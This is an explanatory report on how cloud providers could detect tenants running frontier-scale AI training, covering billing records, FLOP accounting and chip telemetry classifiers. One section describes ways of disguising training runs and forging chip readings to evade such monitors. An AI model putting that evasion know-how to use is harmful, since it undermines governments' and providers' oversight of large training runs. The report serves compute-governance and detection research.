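# Whether cloud operators can tell that a tenant is running a frontier-scale training run

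## Cloud providers, tenants and large training runs

A cloud provider rents out computing hardware that it runs in data centres. Its customer, the tenant, decides what runs on that hardware. AI developers often rent because the specialised chips, and the buildings that house and power them, cost a lot up front. They use the hardware mainly for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) using a large body of data, and for inference, which runs the trained model to produce outputs.

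Training compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A frontier-scale training run uses about 10^26 FLOP or more to train one model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government.

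A rule of that kind depends on somebody noticing the runs that developers fail to report, and the cloud provider is the obvious candidate. A provider nearly always knows that a tenant holds enough hardware for a frontier-scale run, because it allocates the hardware and bills for it. It can often infer that the tenant is training, but it usually cannot see what. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) came to much the same view in *Governing Through the Cloud*, drawing partly on six interviews with commercial providers. They judged it feasible to count a tenant's compute and likely feasible to recognise large-scale training, but impossible for now to check the details of a run without looking at the tenant's code or data. They did not test these judgements, though later experiments have mostly supported the one about recognising training.

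### Four ways to rent

What a provider can observe depends on which layers of the system it still controls while the tenant is using it. The relevant layers are the chips, the software on each server, the network between servers, the building and the electricity meter.

With a virtual machine, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides up a physical server and keeps its users apart. The tenant installs its own operating system on top, and the provider can take some readings from the hypervisor underneath.

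Bare metal removes the software layer that mainly serves to share servers among tenants. Heim and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the tenant rents whole servers and takes responsibility for all the software, while the provider keeps control of the network. They rate data on how busy the chips are as difficult to collect on such servers. This matters especially for large runs, because a tenant that fills thousands of servers by itself has little use for the sharing layer.

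A tenant may also lease a whole site. These contracts vary a good deal. If the tenant brings its own chips and staff, the provider is more like a landlord and knows little beyond how much power and cooling the site uses.

Managed services are at the other end, where the tenant submits a job and the provider's software launches and scales it. Canini, Benson and colleagues (2025) give Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker as examples in *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*.

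| Form of renting | Chips | Server software | Network between servers | Building | Meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Provider owns, tenant uses | Provider's hypervisor under tenant's system | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Bare metal | Provider owns, tenant operates | Tenant | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Whole leased site | Either, by contract | Usually tenant | Usually tenant | Provider, as landlord | Provider, tenant or power company |
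| Managed service | Provider | Provider; tenant supplies the job | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Canini and colleagues, who include an engineer at Microsoft, argue that providers could run AI jobs faster and more cheaply if they knew how the chips in a job communicate, which they mostly don't on rented infrastructure. Because they are concerned with efficiency rather than policing tenants, their account is useful evidence of how little a provider ordinarily learns about a job.

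A data center's power is metered at several points. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site where Meta runs 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Power comes from the grid into main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each, passes through smaller switchboards, and reaches the racks through panels that can carry up to 197.5 kilowatts. Meta relies on sensors at the panels because the readings from the racks' own power supplies are too high. A provider with similar sensors could match each panel to the racks it feeds, and those racks to a tenant.

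In practice, several companies may each handle different layers of the system. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 chips on which the Korean company Upstage trained a model with 102 billion parameters. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Lablup supplied the job-scheduling software, Nvidia the hardware and VAST Data the storage. The five companies pooled their readings, which the system collected every 30 seconds. At one point, a job that should have started within minutes took more than eight hours. Upstage's logs showed only a delay, and the storage readings did not show which pattern of requests had caused it. The partners found the cause after putting all the readings on a single timeline. They were looking for a fault and had Upstage's full cooperation, including access to its logs, which an ordinary provider would not have.

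### How a large run works

Most large models come out of synchronous training, in which thousands of chips work on the same model in step. One cycle goes like this:

1. Compute. Each chip takes its own small batch of data, runs it through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to find how a change in each parameter would alter that error. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient.
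2. Exchange. The chips send their gradients across the network and average them.
3. Update. Every copy of the model changes its parameters by the same amount. In the simplest form, new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + … + g_N)/N, where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from N chips and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Production systems use more elaborate versions of this rule.
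4. Repeat with fresh data.

For most of Upstage's run, each training cycle processed 13,440 pieces of text, 28 for each of 480 chips. The model was too large for one chip, so the engineers split each copy across ten servers and ran six copies at once. Chips therefore had to exchange data during the compute phase as well as after it.

The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a range of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, with the compute phase taking 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. The proportions vary with the model's design. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), models that send each input to only some of their parts can spend more than half the cycle on communication.

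No chip can start the next cycle until the exchange is complete, so the whole job runs only as fast as its slowest component. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which slow components affected 59 per cent of the large training jobs. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in data centres, contrasts this synchronisation with ordinary cloud computing, where tens or hundreds of millions of tiny separate jobs start at staggered times. Inference also has no fixed cycle, because users' requests constantly join and leave the queue.

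The chips have to sit close together because of this exchange. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the chips must combine their gradients every second or so without standing idle for long. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for a small model of 5 billion parameters, split between two data centres, with one second of computing per cycle. To keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time, ordinary synchronous training needs a link of 183 gigabits per second, while a method designed to communicate less needs 3. Such methods weaken the case for a single site, but the usual approach still favours one site with a very fast internal network. Meta's site has a dedicated network for traffic between chips that gives each chip 800 gigabits per second, four times what the general-purpose network offers.

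A developer's single training run may reach the provider as a long series of separate jobs, because large runs last for weeks or months and can be interrupted many times. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips for about three months. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 54 days to train on up to 16,384 H100s, and Lablup reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Engineers save a copy of the model at intervals (a checkpoint) and restart from the latest one after an interruption. Upstage saved a checkpoint roughly every two and a quarter hours during the main phase of its training, and the operators logged 224 separate multi-server training sessions over 73 days of the campaign.

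### Five questions inside "can tell"

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's checks into four tasks: verifying identity, accounting for compute, classifying the work, and verifying its details. The legal threshold adds another question, which falls between the last two tasks.

1. Who is the tenant? Providers collect names, addresses and payment details. A determined customer can falsify much of this, and the company that signs the contract may belong to another.
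2. How much compute does it hold? The provider's own records of which chips it assigned, and for how long, answer this well. Heim and colleagues think it highly difficult or impossible for a tenant to alter them.
3. What kind of work is running? The provider has to infer this from outside signs such as power draw and network traffic. A tenant can change those signs, usually at some cost in speed.
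4. Is it one run above the threshold? The same chips over the same weeks could train one very large model or several smaller ones, or serve a finished model to users. Total compute sets only an upper limit on any single run.
5. What model results? Its design, its training data and its abilities are all customer content (the tenant's code, data and model), which providers by design do not normally inspect.

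Executive Order 14110 counted the compute that went into one model, which is question 4 on this list, but a provider's most reliable evidence answers question 2. Billing records will therefore give a government a short list of tenants that could have done a frontier-scale run, and anything more definite requires inference or the tenant's help.

### Three states

Suppose a developer headquartered in Brazil rents chips from a US provider, in a data centre in Norway. Norway is the host state, the country where the data centre is located. The United States is the provider's home state. Brazil is the tenant's home state, unless the developer's ultimate parent company is in another country, in which case that country is the tenant's home state.

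Norway can reach the building, its staff and the local power company. The United States can reach the provider's head office, including the people who control contracts and customer records. Brazil can reach the developer, the only party of the three that certainly knows what it trained. No government can answer all five questions from its own position, and one government may order something that another prohibits. Heim and colleagues expect such conflicts if the United States requires its providers to collect information on customers in the European Union, given the years of litigation over transatlantic transfers of personal data. They also worry that developers will move their work to countries with less oversight, since remote access makes moving fairly easy.

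### Who is watching whom

A provider monitoring a tenant owns the building and the network, and usually the chips. Most research on detecting training runs instead considers an inspector monitoring a provider, for instance under a treaty. The inspector owns none of this infrastructure and has to allow for the provider cheating.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a verifier with one power meter outside the operator's control, and they test their method on simulated data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measures a single chip's power with an external probe, because an operator could fake the chip's own readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the inspector fit tamper-evident taps to the cluster's network and that both sides check the taps for hidden functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI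 Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud's many customers may all be working for one coordinated actor.

A provider can skip most of this because it reads its own switches and power panels and knows which tenant has which racks. Kimpson and colleagues had to pick out one dominant run, which accounted for 90 per cent of the AI load's peak power, from smaller jobs behind the same meter. On the face of it, a method that works for an inspector should work at least as well for a provider. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine basic readings from each chip, and they similarly argue that anyone with more data can improve on their result.

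This holds better for virtual machines than for bare metal. The tenant in Rahman and Tajdari's study controls its own programs but not the host machine's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. A bare-metal tenant controls the operating system and could interfere with any chip readings that pass through it, so the provider may have to rely on measurements taken outside the server.

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a provider, which would set a stricter bar to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Heim and colleagues think even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when the result is a report to the authorities.

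A provider may also prefer not to look closely at a customer that pays for tens of thousands of chips. The conflict of interest is worst where the developer owns the data centre, because then, as Heim and colleagues point out, the company would be checking itself. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases. Meta's 150-megawatt site is one such case, so a government that wanted to know what was running there would have no outside landlord to ask and would need an inspector's methods.

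## What contracts and bills reveal about the amount of compute

Meta owns its site, but a developer that rents chips has a provider that must track what it delivers in order to bill for it. Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers hold on their tenants into five categories, and for each asked whether providers already collect it and whether a tenant could falsify it. In the table below, a node is a single server and a cluster is a group of servers linked to work together.

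| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the tenant falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes, to charge for the service | Highly difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
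| Node | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable, since providers normally cannot inspect it |

Only the customer and billing rows come from contracts and invoices. They differ a lot in quality because the tenant supplies its own name and address, while the provider generates the billing records.

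The table is based on fairly little evidence. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of six providers (AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft) and held their six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. A privacy policy lists the data a company reserves the right to collect, which may be more than it does collect. Heim and colleagues also note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage.

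Newer work mostly builds on this paper instead of repeating the interviews. The 2026 review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the use of billing records and similar data as highly feasible and already partly operational, but it cites earlier publications for this. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that providers use allocation logs and bills to add up the FLOP each customer used. They call the idea "novel", meaning that nobody does this yet for export controls or in other verification systems. So providers probably have the records, but there is little sign that they routinely turn them into FLOP totals for a government. Lablup's account of Upstage's training run supports the older findings in the cluster and node rows, though it covers only one small cluster.

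Contracts also give a provider advance notice of large training runs. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), pre-training, the main large-scale stage of training, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Heim and colleagues treat a reservation of tens of thousands of chips on one fast network as the simplest way to spot likely large-scale training. The largest tenants are even easier to identify. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates developers' computing capacity. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana, by most reports for Anthropic, so it would know without any detection method that this customer is large.

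### From chip-hours to FLOP

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a tenant used, or could have used. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The theoretical budget needs only billing records, a datasheet and one assumption:

compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100 per cent in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The provider's allocation records show the number of chips and how long they were allocated, and the chip's maker publishes the peak speed. If a tenant rents several types of chip, the provider calculates the compute for each type and adds the results.

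The empirical budget replaces the assumption with measurements. A provider might multiply how busy each chip's cores are by their peak capacity, read the chip's counters of executed instructions, or work from the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory. Most of these readings need privileged software on the server, which a bare-metal provider lacks. Such a provider can still measure power and network traffic, though power does not rise in proportion to work done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers the more direct approach of building meters into the chip itself to measure clock cycles or some other form of activity.

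Avellar and Grunewald combine the two approaches. Providers would use measured utilisation if they have it. Otherwise, they would either apply a default utilisation figure to billed chip-hours or estimate compute from power consumption. They would then check each customer's total against the chip-hours billed.

### How many chips 10^26 FLOP takes

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at a utilisation of 34 per cent. The formula gives a lower number if one uses 989 teraFLOP per second (989 trillion operations a second) as the H100's peak speed:

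- 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds.
- One chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.
- 10^26 ÷ (2.6 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000 chips.

The H100 has several peak speeds, and the right one for ordinary large-scale training in 16-bit number formats is 989 teraFLOP per second. The product page from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, lists 1,979 for these formats, which are common in training. According to an NVIDIA datasheet (2024), that higher figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary large-scale training does not use sparsity.

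The product page also lists 989 as the starred speed for TF32, a more precise number format, but the true TF32 peak is half that. Similarly, 1,979 is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed without sparsity to compare chips.

With the threshold, the 90 days and the 34 per cent held fixed, the number of chips depends on the peak speed, and none of the published speeds gives 60,000. The slower PCIe card is a version of the H100 that plugs into ordinary servers, and its speed comes from another NVIDIA datasheet.

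| Assumed peak speed (teraFLOP per second) | What it corresponds to | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,979 | 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit without | 19,000 |
| 989 | 16-bit without sparsity | 38,000 |
| 756 | 16-bit without sparsity, slower PCIe card | 50,000 |
| 630 | Implied by Heim and colleagues' figures | 60,000 |
| 494 | TF32 without sparsity | 76,000 |

Heim and colleagues state the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation but not the peak speed, so the difference must lie in the peak speed they assumed. Their figures imply a peak of about 630 teraFLOP per second per chip and a sustained speed of about 214, which is 22 per cent of 989 teraFLOP per second. They may have used a slower speed or included a margin that they don't mention. The gap hardly matters for a rough estimate, since both answers are in the tens of thousands of chips. It would matter to a provider that used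 60,000 chips as its cut-off, because a tenant with 40,000 could reach the threshold in the same 90 days.

Epoch AI estimates that a more recent run, which trained Grok 4 for Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. As of July 2026, it listed this as the largest known run. At 989 teraFLOP per second and 34 per cent utilisation, the same formula gives about 191,000 H100s for 90 days. But Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, or only 114,000 chips over 90 days.

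The two estimates are consistent if each chip sustained about 565 teraFLOP per second, or 57 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which would be very good for a run of this size. If the engineers did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, the same speed would be a more ordinary 29 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The inputs may also be wrong, because Epoch AI relied largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". xAI trained Grok 4 on its own hardware, so no cloud provider had a bill that could be used to check the estimates.

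### Why the result is an upper limit

Neither budget gives the size of a single run, since the same chip-hours could have gone into several smaller models or into serving users. Measuring the chips gives a better count of operations but does not show which model they were used for.

Chips also perform some operations that a rule would not count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of recomputation, where chips repeat earlier calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. Recomputation makes a count taken at the chip higher than the workload requires.

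An upper limit on compute is still useful for ruling tenants out. Running at full 16-bit speed throughout, the 16,384 H100s reported for Meta's Llama 3 model could have performed only 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the reported 54 days. If Meta had rented those chips, the provider could have used the bill alone to rule out that the run crossed 10^26 FLOP.

A compute estimate based on billed chip-hours is an upper limit only if the provider assumes a high enough utilisation. Heim and colleagues treat the theoretical budget as an upper limit, but they calculate it with an assumed average, which a tenant with unusually efficient software could exceed. At the default of 34 per cent, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours give 3 × 10^26 FLOP, well below Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26. Both figures exceed the 10^26 threshold, so the error doesn't change the result for Grok 4. But a tenant using 25,000 H100s for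 90 days would fall below the threshold at 34 per cent utilisation (6.5 × 10^25) and above it at 57 per cent (1.1 × 10^26).

A provider that wants a true upper limit should therefore assume 100 per cent utilisation, so that only the number of chip-hours matters. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes at least about 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit arithmetic. The provider will then flag more tenants, since only 13,000 chips running for 90 days reach 28 million hours.

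Outsiders without access to bills estimate a run's compute considerably less accurately. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The 10^26 threshold falls in the middle of that range. Anthropic's cloud providers also could not have determined the run's compute from bills, but they would have known how many chip-hours the company had available.

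### How few tenants pass the filter

Scale is a good first filter because it is expensive to reach. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. At that price, renting 38,000 chips for 90 days costs roughly $157 million to $182 million, and renting 60,000 for the same period costs $246 million to $285 million. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought in March 2024 that very few US companies had spent even $100 million on one training run, and guessed that many more had spent over $10 million (Clark 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*).

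The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There will be fewer tenants than models, because one developer may train several of them and some developers own their hardware.

Computing capacity has grown while the threshold has stayed the same. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, several times as many as a run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

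The filter has almost stopped working for the biggest tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 38,000 chips in the example would have been over a third of OpenAI's capacity at the earlier date and about 2 per cent at the later one. At 34 per cent utilisation, the 2025 fleet could perform 10^26 FLOP roughly every two days. A monthly bill can therefore show that OpenAI has enough hardware for a frontier-scale run, but not whether or when one took place.

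Other large customers will pass the filter without training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier labs. Some of it runs recommendation systems for advertising. A government would need to ask these companies what they are doing, or have the provider ask.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report twice a year, but a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count chip-hours as they accumulate and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. In the 38,000-chip example, a warning at 10 per cent would come after nine days.

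### Why bills are hard to falsify

A tenant can do little to alter the billing records because the provider's systems assign the chips, record when each assignment starts and ends, and produce the invoice. The tenant cannot use a chip that the provider has not assigned to it without breaking into those systems. It can make a busy chip look idle, but it still pays for the hours. The provider also has reasons to keep the count accurate, since an undercount costs it revenue and an overcount will bring a complaint from a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

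A provider can still bill a customer accurately after misidentifying it. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the enhanced checks that banks use for risky clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on the company's ultimate owners. Providers could afford these checks because they have so few customers at this scale.

Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing each customer's declared use of the chips with its known line of business, so that a biology laboratory with very high compute use would prompt questions. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a determined actor could set up or buy a company whose business would justify the compute use. They rate the audits of compute totals as medium. Both ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

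All of this assumes an honest provider. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods rely to some degree on companies that could falsify their own documents. They cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. The case concerned hardware sales, not cloud services, but a provider willing to go to such lengths could also falsify its invoices.

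### Where the accounting fails

Idle hardware is the simplest problem. A tenant with a reservation pays for chips whether it uses them or not, so the theoretical budget includes computation that was never run. A provider can correct for this if it has utilisation readings.

Mixed use is harder to correct for because the chips are actually busy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* expects developers to track compute closely for cost reasons, but identifies sorting it by purpose as the main difficulty. Sorting is harder still for a provider that sees only chip-hours. The provider also can't see chip-hours that the tenant buys from other providers, and Avellar and Grunewald think an audit scheme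 would need providers to share information about such customers.

If a tenant rents chips and sublets them to a developer, the provider's bill shows the tenant's total, not the developer's. Such resale is plausible in the current market. SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to customers including Google and Anthropic, and Google also rents chips to Anthropic. If Google sublet some of the chips it rents from SpaceX, SpaceX's records for those chips would name only Google.

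Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers, but not every developer's bill includes this compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models. OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and instead took 20 per cent of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks that counting this compute or leaving it out could shift its estimates of each company's compute by 10 to 25 per cent.

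A government that sees only payments, not chip-hours, will make larger errors in estimating compute. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at 506,000 H100 equivalents based on its cloud spending, but 384,000 based on its disclosed electrical power. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic ended the year with about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference.

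The method fails almost completely for a landlord that leases out only the building and power. Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to companies that own and operate data centres, and a pure landlord has no chip-hours to count. Its contract specifies megawatts, and converting those into FLOP requires knowing which chips the tenant has installed. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100 and 2,090 watts for each newer GB200, including the chip's share of the surrounding equipment, and counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100s. On those figures, a 40-megawatt site running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP if filled with H100s and about 1.3 × 10^26 if filled with GB200s. The landlord's paperwork would look the same either way.

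## What chip, server and network readings reveal about the kind of work

Chip-hours alone don't show whether a tenant is training a model or serving users, so a provider has to look at how the hardware behaves. Researchers disagree about how much of that behaviour providers can see.

Heim and colleagues report that providers often already collect readings from servers and networks, and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve the service. In *Workload Intelligence* (2025), Huang, Parayil and colleagues call cloud workloads "largely opaque" to the platform that hosts them. They write that the platform typically has information only on which type of virtual machine the tenant ordered, and sometimes one more fact, such as whether the platform may shut the machine down when it needs the capacity. Most of them work at Microsoft, so they have firsthand knowledge of a large cloud.

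### What tenants declare and what providers measure

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Huang and colleagues mostly complain about what tenants tell the platform. The preprint of their paper (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024) describes several practices that require providers to measure how busy machines are. For example, providers put more virtual machines on a server than it could run at full load, and one rule for choosing suitable virtual machines is that their processors stay below 65 per cent busy for 95 per cent of the time. Providers also advise customers who underuse a large machine to move to a smaller one.

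Providers have more trouble telling what the work is for, such as whether a busy machine is answering users or running a job that could wait until the night. Huang and colleagues doubt that providers' guesses about this are accurate, and think that providers act cautiously as a result.

Heim and colleagues did not look closely at rented AI clusters in their interviews. Neither did Huang and colleagues, who surveyed 990 of one cloud company's internal workloads and got answers for 188, including web search and office software.

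*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at Huawei Cloud where hundreds of internal users and partner companies train language models. The engineers who run it know which machines each tenant has rented, but not how many jobs the tenant is running or which machines belong to which job, because tenants prefer to keep their settings private. The provider has to rely on measurements to find this out.

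### Virtual machines and bare metal

Readings from an AI chip normally pass through its driver, the program an operating system uses to control the chip. Whoever runs the operating system also controls the readings. In a managed service, that is the provider.

A cloud provider can use its hypervisor to see how much processor time, disk and network capacity each virtual machine uses. But Canini and colleagues describe tenants who rent virtual machines with direct access to the AI chips. The chip's driver is then part of the tenant's own system, so the provider does not automatically see the chip's readings through the hypervisor.

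On bare metal, the provider runs no software on the server's main processor. But many servers have a small management controller that runs separately from the operating system and can report basic readings such as temperature and power, though how much chip data it passes on varies with the hardware. Canini and colleagues also mention infrastructure processing units, separate processors that can run a provider's software out of the tenant's reach. They want to use these to speed up communication between chips, but the units could also let a provider see a server's network traffic.

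| Reading | Virtual machine | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips the tenant holds, and for how long | Provider's records | Provider's records |
| Use of the server's processor and disks | Hypervisor | Mostly needs software on the tenant's system |
| Chip readings such as memory use and clock speed | Depends on whose software controls the chip | Mostly needs software on the tenant's system |
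| Traffic between servers | Network switches | Network switches |
| Traffic between chips in one server | Chip readings, where available | Mostly needs software on the tenant's system |
| Power drawn by the racks | Sensors at the power panels | Sensors at the power panels |

A tenant doing a frontier-scale run is likely to use bare-metal servers, so the provider can rely on its own records and on readings from its switches and power panels. It gets chip readings only if the tenant agrees to share them or the contract requires it.

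### Nine readings a second apart

Chip readings are quite informative when a provider has them. Early evidence came from the 2022 MIT Supercloud dataset, which covers more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data could tell ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the workloads, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Telling model designs apart is also a different task from telling training from inference, and nobody in these studies was trying to hide what they were running.

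Rahman and Tajdari took on both of those gaps. They used nine readings that every recent NVIDIA chip provides:

- how busy the chip is, and how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory
- the data sent and received over the link between the chip and the rest of the server

The nine basic readings were taken once a second and caused practically no slowdown. More detailed tools exist, but one that records every small program on the chip slows the work by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which no paying customer would accept.

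The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent NVIDIA data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs.

The classifier works in three steps:

1. It cuts each run into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
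2. It turns each window into 166 numbers, including averages, ranges, and measures of how regularly the readings rise and fall.
3. It passes these numbers to 400 decision trees, which vote on whether the window shows training.

To test the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and classified each group with trees built from the other four. The classifier was right for 98.2 per cent of windows. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari present these results as a baseline for ordinary work, but the results cover 1,396 runs, nearly the whole dataset, so they must include disguised runs.

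The classifier was also right more than 99 per cent of the time when it was trained on undisguised work from eight chip models and tested on a ninth. A provider would therefore not need to build a new classifier for each generation of hardware, as long as it had data from several others. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than guessing when tested on data-centre chips.

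### How it does against disguise

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to make training look like something else, measured how often the current classifier caught the disguised training, and rebuilt the classifier with the new examples included. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. The most useful test leaves one family out, builds the classifier from the others, and checks whether it recognises the omitted family.

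| Test | Share of training caught |
|---|---|
| Disguise of a kind the classifier had seen | 100% |
| Unseen disguise, average of 18 families | 95.2% |
| Unseen disguise, training spread over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Unseen disguise by an evader who had studied the previous classifier | 43–87% |

The average is 95.2 per cent, but the classifier caught one family only 59 per cent of the time. The lowest figure in the table, 43 per cent, is for a disguised form of fine-tuning that changes a small part of an existing model, which is very different from a frontier-scale run. The results for training over several chips are more relevant and also the best.

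A version of the classifier trained only on ordinary work did much worse, missing some families of disguised work almost completely. Evaders who knew the internals of the fourth-round classifier escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time, until Rahman and Tajdari rebuilt the classifier. A provider would have to keep its classifier secret, keep updating it, or both.

It is less clear how far any of this applies to a very large run:

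- **Scale.** No machine had more than eight chips, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A frontier-scale run occupies thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect the extra communication to make training easier to recognise, which is plausible but untested.
- **Duration.** The experiments took about 65 hours in all, so the average run lasted under three minutes. A real run lasts weeks and includes restarts, checkpoints and idle stretches.
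- **Variety.** The data leaves out inference services with many simultaneous users, and also large data-processing jobs. A provider's false alarms would probably come from work like this.
- **Hardware.** They tested only NVIDIA chips. Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, would need their own readings and their own tests.
- **Frequency.** The partners in Upstage's training run collected readings every 30 seconds. At that rate, a 30-second window holds a single reading and the pattern over time disappears. Longer windows might make up for it, but Rahman and Tajdari tried only one reading a second.

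Even one reading a second is too slow to show individual training cycles, which also take about a second. The classifier must be relying on slower patterns, which may well look different in a run of 40,000 chips.

The method also assumes that the readings are genuine, but Rahman and Tajdari say that an evader with enough control over the software could forge them. To prevent this, they call for a protected path for reading the counters, signed data, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. A bare-metal provider has none of these by default, but it could compare the chip readings with those from its own power sensors, which the tenant cannot reach. In a test on one desktop computer, some methods of disguising the workload made the CPU work so hard that the extra power was measurable at the wall socket, although it did not appear in the monitored chip's own readings.

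Rahman and Tajdari also say that hiding a training run is prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but they did not measure the expense, and they list the loss of speed as a question for later work. A rough calculation partly supports them. If a tenant's chips spent only a tenth of their time on training, the tenant would need ten times the chip-hours to train the same model. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would become 380,000, and the rent for 90 days would rise from under $200 million to more than $1.5 billion. But a developer with millions of users needs most of those chips anyway for other work, which pays for itself.

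### Does training's extra energy have to show?

Rahman and Tajdari argue on physical grounds that detection should eventually beat evasion. The backward step, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, and inference has only the forward step. Training on a given number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number. They argue that a tenant can move this energy use around but cannot avoid it without giving up the training.

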